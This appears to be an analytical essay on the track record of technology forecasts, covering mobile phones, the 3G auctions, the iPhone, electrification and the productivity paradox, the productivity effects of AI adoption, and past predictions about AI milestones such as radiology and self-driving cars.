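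McCaw drew the opposite conclusion from AT&T's filing and started buying licences, which then cost about $4.50 per resident of the area they covered. In 1989 he paid $350 per resident for a rival's licences. AT&T bought his company in 1994 for $11.5 billion to get back into the business.

AT&T made a much better forecast in 1991, when it asked more than 1,000 people about a pocket-sized phone that worked almost anywhere. It estimated that over half of American households would be interested once such services had been widely available for ten years. By the end of 2000, the country had slightly more than one mobile subscription per household. The comparison is rough, because some households had several phones and others had none, and AT&T had screened the people it interviewed. But AT&T had asked about a phone like those people later bought, rather than counting buyers of the phones already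 on sale.

### The 3G auctions

By 2000 the industry did not want to underestimate mobile phones again. European governments were selling licences for third-generation (3G) networks, which would bring fast internet access to phones. The British auction ended on 27 April 2000 and raised £22.5 billion, about 2.5% of the country's yearly income, according to Binmore and Klemperer (2001), two economists who helped design it. The European auctions together raised more than $100 billion (Klemperer, 2001).

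These sums are an imperfect guide to what the bidders expected. Operators paid about 650 euros per inhabitant in Britain and 615 in Germany, but 100 in Austria and 20 in Switzerland, for licences of similar value. In *How (Not) to Run Auctions*, Klemperer attributes the differences to auction rules that made it easy for companies to collude or that discouraged newcomers, and to the order in which countries held their sales. The most a company would pay depended on its optimism about mobile data, but it could pay much less where it faced little competition.

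A company that pays in advance also needs its customers to arrive on time. The British licences ran for about 20 years. If the operators' cost of capital was 10% a year, they had to earn about £2.6 billion a year above their other costs to recover the £22.5 billion they had paid. That was £3.70 a month from every person in Britain. If the earnings started five years late, the amount to recover would have grown to £36 billion, with only 15 years left. The operators would then have needed £4.8 billion a year, about 80% more.

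The earnings did start late. According to RCR Wireless' *#TBT*, the investment bank Unterberg, Towbin forecast in early 2001 that 600 million people would use data on their phones within five years, up from about 30 million in 2000. The bank's analyst compared wireless data to the wired internet of five years earlier. Mobile broadband subscriptions worldwide reached 600 million in about 2009, though counting slow, text-based services would give an earlier date.

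The first British 3G network opened in March 2003. In the United States, only 8% of mobile subscribers had any mobile internet service at the end of 2002, and AT&T's former wireless division cut its planned 3G launch from 13 cities to four. Two of the six companies that won German licences, at more than 8 billion euros each, never launched a 3G service. By the end of 2009, 55.8 million Americans subscribed to mobile internet services, according to FCC figures in Converge Digest (2011), and the problem was now too much demand rather than too little. Elmer-DeWitt (2009) reports in *AT&T* that iPhone owners were complaining about the company's slow network, although its technology chief insisted that other phones were adding to the traffic.

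The bidders were right about mobile data but several years early. The comparison with the wired internet did not account for the devices people owned. In 1995 millions of people already had a computer with a large screen and a keyboard that they could use for the web, whereas in 2001 hardly anyone had a phone on which the web was worth using.

### Ballmer, Christensen and Windows Phone

In April 2007, two months before the iPhone went on sale, Steve Ballmer told *USA Today* that it had "no chance" of winning significant market share, a remark Luu counts against him. Ballmer thought $500 was too much for a phone. He guessed that Apple might get 2% or 3% of the 1.3 billion phones sold each year, and said he would rather have Microsoft's software on 60% to 80% of them. He had also said in January that business customers would not want a phone without a keyboard.

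Ballmer's estimate of the iPhone's market share held up for longer than people remember. By Gartner's count, the iPhone made up 2.9% of all phones sold in 2010, though its share was about 12% by 2015. Ballmer also conceded that Apple might make a lot of money, and it did. By October 2008 Apple already ranked third in the world in mobile phone revenue (Elmer-DeWitt, 2008, *Dumb iPhone predictions*). Ballmer's mistake was to treat the price as fixed, as the forecasters of 1980 had done. In 2008 the price to customers fell to $199 because AT&T paid part of the cost and recovered it through the monthly bill. Ballmer said in 2016 that he wished he had thought of that.

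Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School reached a similar conclusion from his own theory. He had argued that leading companies tend to lose to cheap, inferior products, which he called disruptive, because the companies do not think low-end customers are worth fighting for. When a newcomer offers their best customers a better product, the companies fight back and usually win. The iPhone was a better phone, so Nokia and the others had every reason to fight back. Christensen told *BusinessWeek* in June 2007 that his theory predicted Apple would not succeed.

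Christensen later decided that he had compared the iPhone with the wrong product. It was cheap and limited next to a laptop, which made it the kind of disruptive product his theory predicts will win. The theory gives opposite forecasts depending on what the iPhone is compared with, and he found the second comparison only after he knew the result.

In early 2011, the research firms IDC and Gartner had four years of sales figures, but they too were wrong in their forecasts of smartphone market shares for 2015.

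| System | IDC's forecast | Gartner's forecast | Actual share, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 45.4% | 48.8% | About 81% |
| Windows Phone | 20.9% | 19.5% | About 2% |
| iPhone | 15.3% | 17.2% | About 16% |
| BlackBerry | 13.7% | 11.1% | Under 1% |

Nokia had announced in February 2011 that it would replace its own system, Symbian, with Microsoft's. IDC expected Symbian to have 20.9% of the market in 2011 and forecast the same share for Windows Phone in 2015. It seemed to assume that Nokia's customers would follow the company, but they bought Android phones instead. Developers wrote their apps for the two largest systems first, which made the smaller ones less attractive to buyers and gave developers even less reason to write for them. A forecast of four steady shares was bound to fail in a market that was settling on two systems, though both firms' forecasts for the iPhone were close.

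### Asking the experts about 2020

Elon University and the Pew Research Center surveyed groups of experts about 2020 four times, in 2005–06, 2007–08, 2009–10 and 2011. They drew their list of experts from government bodies, technology businesses, think tanks and academic networks. Each survey received several hundred to about a thousand replies. Respondents chose to take part, and some did so several times, so the results describe only the people who responded.

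In *Predicting the Internet*, Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020) revisited eight of the topics, one of which had two questions. The scores below are for the majority's view. The dates come from the review's detailed section because its summary gives different dates for two of the questions.

| Statement about 2020 | Asked | Vote | What happened | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile communication is available to anyone, anywhere, at extremely low cost | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Networks reached most people, but prices varied enormously | Wrong | Right |
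| English is so indispensable online that it displaces some languages | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | English led, but other languages thrived | Right | Right |
| Most people in advanced societies can get more done in virtual reality than in the real world, and many become addicted | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Virtual reality remained a niche | Wrong | Wrong |
| Most well-equipped users spend part of the day in augmented or virtual worlds | 2007–08 | 55% agreed | Some people used camera filters and games | Wrong | Partly right |
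| The internet has made people significantly more tolerant | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | Many experts feared the opposite | Right | Right |
| Few lines divide work from personal time, "and that's OK" | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | The pandemic sent office workers home | Partly right | Right |
| The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | Nobody agreed on a measure | Unproven | Unproven |
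| Online cooperation makes institutions significantly more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 72% agreed | Change was slow and uneven | Unproven | Partly right |
| Technology firms must follow norms that protect users from governments | 2011 | 51% agreed | Some firms resisted and others helped the censors | Wrong | Wrong |

Lee Rainie, one of the reviewers, is too generous when he calls most of the predictions "striking in their accuracy" in Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020). Of the seven statements that a majority accepted, none clearly came true as written, and the two clear successes were statements that a majority correctly rejected. Most of the statements joined several claims, which made them easier to reject correctly than to accept correctly. Many votes were also so close that the group had hardly made a forecast. The reviewers chose nine of 33 questions, so the table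 doesn't show the success rate for the whole series.

The mobile phone forecast is the most impressive, because experts made it before the iPhone existed, when a third of American adults had no mobile phone. By 2020, about 93% of the world's people lived within reach of a 3G network or better. But only 53.6% used the internet in 2019, and a gigabyte of mobile data cost an average of $75.20 in Zimbabwe and 88 cents in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some respondents had warned that companies without competitors would charge too much. The consultant Louis Naugès correctly expected mobile internet to dominate, but he also expected speeds of at least a gigabit per second everywhere, far faster than ordinary 4G users got.

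Vogels and colleagues call the prediction about work and home "indisputably true", largely because of the pandemic. Phones and laptops had been blurring the line between the two for years. But the prediction also said that workers would give up the boundary willingly and be better off for it, and office closures forced by a virus are poor evidence for that.

The Canadian researcher Stephen Downes had expected industrial-age institutions to be well on the way to being replaced by 2020. He told the reviewers that he was surprised by how slowly this had happened, and that it would take another ten years. He attributed the delay to inertia, since people rarely change how an organisation works until they see a compelling reason and an easy way to do it.

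### What the question about intelligence left out

The 81% vote was the largest majority in the review. Respondents had to choose between the views of Nicholas Carr, the writer who predicted the rise of the cloud, and the futurist Jamais Cascio. In 2008 Carr had asked in *The Atlantic* whether Google was making people stupid. Cascio replied that people who lived with the new technology were getting better at solving unfamiliar problems.

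Carr said in 2020 that later research had supported him, and cited experiments in which people did worse on mental tests when their phone was merely nearby. Other researchers who tried to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. Cascio said he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion. He explained that futurists had thought of the internet as a technology of the mind, and had taken "mind" to mean intelligence. They paid attention to search engines and blogs, which helped people find information, but too little to the tools people used to talk to each other.

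Both answers to the question were about whether people would become smarter or more stupid, not whether they would become angrier, lonelier or more anxious. Even if every respondent had chosen the correct answer, they would not have predicted what Cascio now considers the main development of the 2010s. Some internet enthusiasts in the 1990s also overlooked these emotional effects.

One of the better predictions came from Christine Boese, a digital strategist who had written her 1998 doctoral thesis on polarised arguments in online groups. In 2007–08 she correctly predicted that people with extreme views would find more support online than face to face, though she did not expect the hostility to spread so far into life offline. Her study of how people already behaved on the internet was a better guide than what the technology could do.

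Cascio may now be overcorrecting. In 2018, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, and the participants became slightly happier and less polarised about political issues. These effects are real but modest, and a four-week experiment can't measure how ten years of Facebook affected a whole society.

### Bank tellers

After American banks began installing cash machines in 1969, the number of tellers rose from roughly 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 in 2008, though it had seemed obvious that tellers would lose their jobs. People often cite this to calm fears about automation, and the American vice president, JD Vance, cited it in a May 2025 interview about AI.

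The economist James Bessen gave the standard explanation in 2015. Cash machines took over much of the routine work, so the number of tellers needed in the average urban branch fell from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas to compete for customers. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

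Bessen's two figures do not quite produce an increase:

13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93

By this calculation, urban branches employed about 7% fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988. New branches replaced most of the lost jobs but not all, so the growth in total teller jobs must have come from other years or other places. Banks expanded partly because branches became cheaper, and partly because states and then Congress removed limits on where banks could open them, most importantly in 1994. If those limits had stayed, cash machines might have cut teller jobs much sooner.

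After 2008 the number of tellers fell to about 350,000 by 2023, and banks closed roughly a fifth of their branches. Mobile banking is a likely cause. Cash machines did part of a branch's work, but customers who could deposit a cheque by photographing it had little reason to visit a branch. In surveys by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the share of US households with bank accounts that mainly used mobile banking rose from 9.5% in 2015 to 48% in 2023. The share that mainly used a teller fell from 28% in 2015 to 15% in 2021.

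The spread of 3G provides better evidence. In a 2022 working paper, the economists Erica Jiang, Gloria Yu and Jinyuan Zhang compared parts of the United States that got 3G coverage at different times, and found that banks closed branches as it arrived. This comparison makes it harder to attribute the closures to a national event such as the financial crisis. But phones cannot explain the start of the decline in branches, because in 2013 only about 6% of households with accounts banked mainly by phone. Mergers, the crisis and the shift from cash to cards must account for much of the early decline, and the pandemic sped up the later decline.

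## Electrification, computers and the delay before productivity rises

Cash machines had been in American banks for almost forty years before the number of tellers began to fall. In the 1980s, economists noticed a similar delay across the whole economy. Companies were buying computers in large numbers, yet productivity was growing more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s, when few companies had one.

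The puzzle is named after Robert Solow, a Nobel prizewinner at MIT, who wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Many writers get the source wrong, but Stand-Up Economist's *Solow's computer age quote a definitive citation* established it. *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, by Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, reprints the preceding sentence, in which Solow made the odder observation that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan, rather than just failing to rise.

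*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) cites official figures from the time showing that American output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3% from 1972 to 1988 and 0.8% from 1988 to 1996.

One explanation was that computers were not really everywhere. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, lists it first among the common answers, because computers were still a small part of the country's equipment. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that between 1987 and 1993 hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and its stock grew by 17% a year, while software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%. Multiplying each share by its growth rate gives the contribution to yearly economic growth, in percentage points:

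0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 ≈ 0.26

A gain of a quarter of a point from computers could easily go unnoticed in a slowdown of about two points. This explains why computers didn't offset the slowdown, but not what caused it.

Others blamed faulty statistics, which explain part of the slowdown but not most of it. The output of banks and shops is harder to measure than that of steelworks, and hard-to-measure industries had grown from about 50% to 60% of private output. Paul David and Moses Abramovitz calculated that even on extreme assumptions this shift accounted for only 12% of the slowdown. Later revisions to the statistics did raise the growth rates for the 1990s.

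Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, offered a third explanation in a short 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". He thought people were looking for productivity gains too early. Someone in 1900 could have made Solow's complaint about dynamos, or electric generators. Carr later used the history of electricity to predict who would supply computing, but David was interested in what happened inside the factories that bought electric power.

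### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

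The first electric motors in factories drove the same kind of shafts and belts that steam engines had. In the 1890s, the owners of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, put motors in the basement near the steam engines the motors replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms this way.

Some manufacturers then gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric used 43 motors this way at its plant in Schenectady, New York. A manager could shut down one department and keep the others running, which typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%. But fuel made up at most about 3% of a product's cost, so saving a quarter of it lowered the total cost by less than 1%.

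The large gains came when manufacturers put a motor on every machine and took down the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, move them when the work changed, and run cranes overhead. The buildings no longer had to support heavy shafting, so manufacturers could build lighter, single-storey factories where materials moved straight through. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Satisfied manufacturers were probably the most likely to report, but even a third of that gain would have been worth far more than any saving on coal.

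Engineers predicted the switch to individual motors long before factories made it. In 1904 one of them, G. S. Dunn, was "perfectly confident" that individual motors would "soon" drive even very small machines. He was right about what the motors could do, but he expected factories to adopt them about twenty years too early. Group drive still had defenders in 1926, and a shoe factory in Maine used a motor to turn its old line shafts until 1962.

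### The forty-year delay

The table combines figures from David, Devine, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving American factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

These shares include motors that merely turned old shafts, so the redesign of factories lagged even further behind.

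According to David and Wright, manufacturers waited mainly because their old plants still worked. Replacing a building to get a better layout did not pay until it wore out or the firm needed to expand. Electricity from public utilities also became much cheaper after about 1914.

The Huxiu essay left open whether the lack of a power network or the need to reorganise factories had delayed electrification. According to Devine's figures, manufacturers generated the electricity for 60% to 70% of their motor capacity themselves between 1899 and 1909. These firms did not have to wait for a network, yet most still took decades to rebuild around the motor. Reorganisation was therefore the more important cause of delay inside factories, and it is the one that could also delay AI.

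David and Wright track *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labour and capital together, in American manufacturing. It grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

Higher wages may also have contributed to the acceleration in productivity growth. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. This gave employers a new reason to save labour and keep experienced workers. An online summary of David's article, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, reports that the spread of electric motors accounted statistically for about half of the acceleration. That share is uncertain because an industry that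 was already thriving would have built more new factories and so installed more motors.

### David's article as a forecast

History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* calls David's article "prescient", and official figures, rounded here, support that description.

| Period | Yearly growth in US output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.8% |
| 1973–1995 | About 1.5% |
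| 1995–2005 | About 3% |
| 2005–2019 | About 1.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2% |

Five years after the article appeared, productivity growth roughly doubled. Lenient scoring would count this as a success, but strict scoring is impossible because David gave no date and later denied having made a prediction at all. He wrote in 2000 that the history showed only that it had been "too soon to be disappointed" in 1990. It did not show that a surge had to come, or when.

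His caution was wise, because the dynamo's timeline would have given the wrong dates for computers. Factory productivity began to surge about 38 years after Edison's first New York power station opened in 1882. The same delay after the first microprocessor, in 1971, would have put the start of the computer surge in 2009. The actual surge was over by then, and productivity grew slowly in the 2010s, when a boom should have followed if the analogy held.

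David also explained why the largest effect should come late. Suppose a new method cuts costs by a fraction c, and a share s of production uses it. Average cost is then 1 − cs, and productivity grows at a rate of

c × (yearly rise in s) ÷ (1 − cs)

On an S-curve, s rises fastest at 50%. The divisor keeps shrinking after that, so the peak comes somewhat after 50%. Factories passed 50% around 1919, just as their productivity surge began. David's index measures computers' share of the services that businesses got from all their equipment. That share was still about 38% in 1997, two years into the productivity surge associated with computers.

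David made one forecast that can be tested. In 2000 he thought that networked hand-held "information appliances" and the spread of working from home offered a realistic prospect of faster productivity growth across the older industries. Both became widespread, smartphones during the years of slow productivity growth after 2007 and home working during the pandemic. Like the futurists of earlier decades, David predicted the technology better than its economic consequences, although he had in mind specialised tools for particular jobs rather than the general-purpose phones most people got.

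### Gordon's and Crafts's objections

The economist Robert Gordon doubted that computing was comparable to electricity. In *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), he attributed the faster productivity growth of the late 1990s to quicker technical progress in making durable goods, including computers, and to heavy investment in computers elsewhere. He found no acceleration in the trend of total factor productivity in the other 88% of the economy. The 1920s surge had reached nearly every branch of manufacturing, so on Gordon's figures the two episodes were similar only in the national total.

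Gordon also argued that each improvement in computing was worth less than the one before. A typist who gets a word processor no longer has to retype a page to correct a mistake, but a computer ten times as fast does not make anyone type faster. He concluded that computing's greatest contributions were already in the past. He was too early, since productivity grew quickly for another four or five years, and retailers and wholesalers that used computers accounted for much of the growth. After 2005 his view looked much better. But it would have been a poor forecast of what computers could do, because twenty years of cheaper computing also made modern AI possible.

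The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, however, found that steam raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first such a small part of the economy (summarised in Kishtainy, 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*). By comparison, computing raised productivity with unprecedented speed. On this view, Solow's paradox came from expecting too much of computers, which had been contributing to productivity for years while something else dragged it down.

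Crafts's finding suggests that societies are getting faster at using new technologies, and Kishtainy expects AI to have its effect sooner than earlier technologies did. The pattern depends heavily on which date is chosen as the start of each technology.

| Technology | Productivity rise | Delay from a late start | Delay from an early start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | After 1830 | 61 years (Watt's patent, 1769) | 118 years (Newcomen's engine, 1712) |
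| Electricity | About 1920 | 38 years (Edison's New York station, 1882) | 89 years (Faraday's generator, 1831) |
| Computers | About 1995 | 24 years (microprocessor, 1971) | 44 years (UNIVAC, 1951) |

The delays get shorter in both columns, which supports Crafts. But a forecaster who dates computers from UNIVAC, an early commercial machine, and electricity from Edison would find a longer delay for computers. The possible starting dates for AI are even further apart, since researchers founded the field in 1956 and ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

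### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed David's story into a theory of mismeasurement, which they call the productivity J-curve. When firms adopt a general-purpose technology, they put a great deal of labour into redesigning work and training people. Accountants record the cost of that labour but don't count the new methods as output. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* also concludes from David's work that a useful innovation can seem to hurt productivity at first.

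Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make 10 units a year. For two years, 10 of them stop making goods to develop new methods. In the third year, all 100 make goods using the improved methods.

| Year | Workers making goods | Units made | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting new methods at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 90 | 900 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
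| 2 | 90 | 900 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,150 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

Measured productivity first falls by 10%, although nobody has become less efficient. In year 3 it rises by 28%, but the real improvement is 15%.

Even the 15% gain overstates the technology's effect, because the firm gave up 200 units of output to develop its methods. If the methods last ten years, they lose 20 units of value each year, and if the firm expects a 10% return on what it invested, it needs another 20 units in the first year. So 40 of the 150 extra units compensate for the earlier investment, and total factor productivity rises by 11%, although statisticians who never counted the investment will report 15%.

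Measured productivity growth is wrong only while hidden investment is changing. A firm that kept 10 workers on new methods forever would always look less productive than it was, but its measured growth rate would be correct. This gives a rough test of the theory for a whole country. For hidden work to lower measured American productivity growth by one percentage point in a given year, firms would have to move an extra 1% of all labour, or roughly 1.6 million workers, onto it.

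The weakness of the J-curve is that wasted effort and investment look the same in the official figures. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used share prices to tell them apart, reasoning that investors will pay more for a firm with valuable methods. After allowing for the hidden investment that went with computers, they estimated that American total factor productivity was about 16% higher than the official level by the end of 2017. But share prices also rise when a firm gains a monopoly or investors are too optimistic, so some of that 16% may not reflect higher productivity.

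### How fast people are taking up AI

Americans have taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found in representative surveys that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using it by late 2024. An update, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), put the figure at 54.6%, about three years after ChatGPT appeared. PC use had reached about 20% three years after IBM launched its model in 1981, and internet use about 30% three years after the internet opened fully to commercial traffic in 1995.

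This comparison favours AI because the PC's first users had to buy an expensive machine, while most people tried ChatGPT free on a device they already owned. AI has no such lead at work, where employers also have to make changes. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, from July 2026, finds that AI is spreading there at the same pace as the PC did in the 1980s. TechInformed reports that 43% of American workers said they used AI on the job in January 2026.

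Surveys also differ in what they count as adoption. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, point out that the United States is ahead of Europe in AI adoption when researchers ask workers but behind when they ask firms.

David's history of electrification suggests asking whether firms have reorganized work around AI or only added it to their existing processes. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that at least a fifth of workers used it in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks. In most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half did, and some people used it for many more tasks than others doing similar work. This suggests that individuals are choosing to use AI themselves, because people in the same job would presumably use it in similar ways if their employers had redesigned the job.

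Software is far easier to replace than a factory, so the redesign could go faster this time. But *The Dynamo & the Computer* notes David's point that a firm's records and procedures never wear out. An insurer is never forced to abandon a form it has used since 1985 the way a manufacturer with a leaking roof eventually had to build a new factory.

### What AI has done to productivity so far

Controlled studies find that AI has large effects on some tasks. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among beginners. Effects on whole jobs have been smaller. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records for 2023 and 2024. AI users reported saving about 3% of their time,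 and their pay and hours hardly changed.

People's own estimates of how much time AI saves them can be unreliable. In early 2025 the evaluation group METR timed 16 experienced programmers on real tasks. The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save.

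*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that industries using more AI had faster productivity growth, by similar amounts in Europe and the United States. It found no clear link between AI use and employment, and it did not establish that AI caused the faster growth. Industries such as software and finance adopt most new technology early, and their productivity might have grown faster anyway. An Atlanta Fed working paper from March 2026, described by TechInformed, also found gains that varied by sector and predicted that they would grow during the year. Firms in the St. Louis Fed's survey mostly reported using AI to produce more with the staff they had.

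US productivity has picked up. It grew at an annualised rate of 4.1% in the second quarter of 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put third-quarter growth at 4.9%. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the jump to heavy investment in AI. But quarterly figures swing too widely to show much. Productivity averaged 2.2% higher in 2025 than in 2024, according to official figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*.

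The trend in U.S. productivity growth depends on the starting date. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculates growth of 2.7% a year since the beginning of 2023. That date fits the arrival of ChatGPT, but it leaves out the fall in productivity in 2022 while counting the recovery from it. Measured from late 2019, before the pandemic, growth was 2.2% a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). This is clearly better than the 1.5% of the years before but well short of the boom after 1995. Manufacturing productivity has grown only 0.3% a year since late 2019, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*.

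Bick and colleagues estimated from workers' reported time savings that AI could have raised American productivity by up to 1.3% in total since ChatGPT appeared. At Batten's rate, productivity rose by about 7.6% between the start of 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so AI would account for at most about a sixth of the rise. The rest would have other causes, possibly the recovery from 2022 or the many businesses that people started during the pandemic.

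### Forecasts for the next ten years

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, published the best-known low forecast that year. He estimated that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years. He put the average cost saving on these tasks at 14.4%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

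Total factor productivity would therefore be about 0.66% higher after ten years, a gain of less than 0.07% a year. In 2023, Goldman Sachs had predicted that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in American output per hour over the ten years after most firms adopted it. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got between 0.1 and 1.2 points a year, with a median of about 0.7. The formula is sound for small changes, so most of the disagreement is about its three inputs.

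Acemoglu's numbers already look too low. He expected firms to automate fewer than 5% of tasks (0.20 × 0.23) by about 2034. If at least a fifth of workers use AI for 40% of their tasks, and the tasks take equal time, AI already assists with at least 8% of work. This doesn't refute him outright, because using AI for a task may not cut its cost by the 14.4% he estimated. But he based his savings estimates on experiments with the chatbots of 2023, and current systems can complete tasks that were beyond those chatbots.

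The effect Acemoglu predicted is too small for the official statistics to confirm, even if his forecast is exactly right. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it first thought. That revision was three times as large as the yearly effect he predicted. Goldman Sachs predicted an extra 1.5 points a year, which would be easy to detect.

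## How forecasts about AI have fared

Acemoglu and Goldman Sachs were forecasting the 2030s, so nobody can check their forecasts yet. But researchers have been predicting when AI would reach particular milestones since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. The most famous forecasts set dates that were far too early, and people still cite them as a reason to doubt new ones. Since about 2021, AI has more often improved faster than forecasters expected.

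### Herbert Simon's twenty years

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, told an audience in 1957 that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", according to a review of early forecasts by Open Philanthropy (2016). A year later he and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years (University at Buffalo, *Philosophy of Computer Science*). It took 39 years for a computer, IBM's Deep Blue, to beat the human champion in a match.

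In his best-known forecast, Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) calls this wrong but suggests that only the timing may have been off. Machines in 1985 could do very little of people's work, and in late 2026 they still cannot do most physical jobs. Simon was forecasting what machines would be able to do, though people often misread him as predicting mass unemployment. He argued in the same book that people would keep their jobs, because employers would use them wherever they had the greatest advantage over machines.

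Claims by sceptics of the time could also become outdated quickly. RealClearHistory quotes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". That was true when he wrote it, but a program beat him two years later.

Simon was also more optimistic than many of his colleagues. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie polled people attending a lecture series in London, and most expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). Their rarely quoted forecast, which meant 2022 at the earliest, has held up well.

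### Radiologists ten years on

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years", a period that ended in the autumn of 2026.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that their employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. An ageing population needs more scans, and doctors order more of them.

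The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton make the remark, distinguishes in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* between the prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task and the advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on much that was not. The prediction has held up better. In a 2020 study, a Google program read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists. But radiologists read many kinds of image and also talk to patients and other doctors. An essay by Deena Mousa cites a study in which radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time reading images.

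According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and expected progress too soon, but had the direction right. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate. That is a different forecast, so even a lenient scorer shouldn't count its success toward his original one.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists could have caused a serious shortage. If radiologists work for about 35 years, training none for ten years would eventually leave the profession short by more than a quarter. Hospitals ignored the advice, but a doctor in training reported in the New Republic knowing at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

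### Self-driving cars

Car and technology executives gave many dates for self-driving cars between 2015 and 2020.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver in 2017 |
| Ford, August 2016: cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing fleets by 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
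| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016: self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Human drivers provided almost all of them |
| Musk, April 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Texas in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

All four were wrong under strict scoring, but the technology worked. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By early 2026 it was giving about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. A 2015 forecast that ordinary people in one city would ride in driverless cars by 2020 would have been right.

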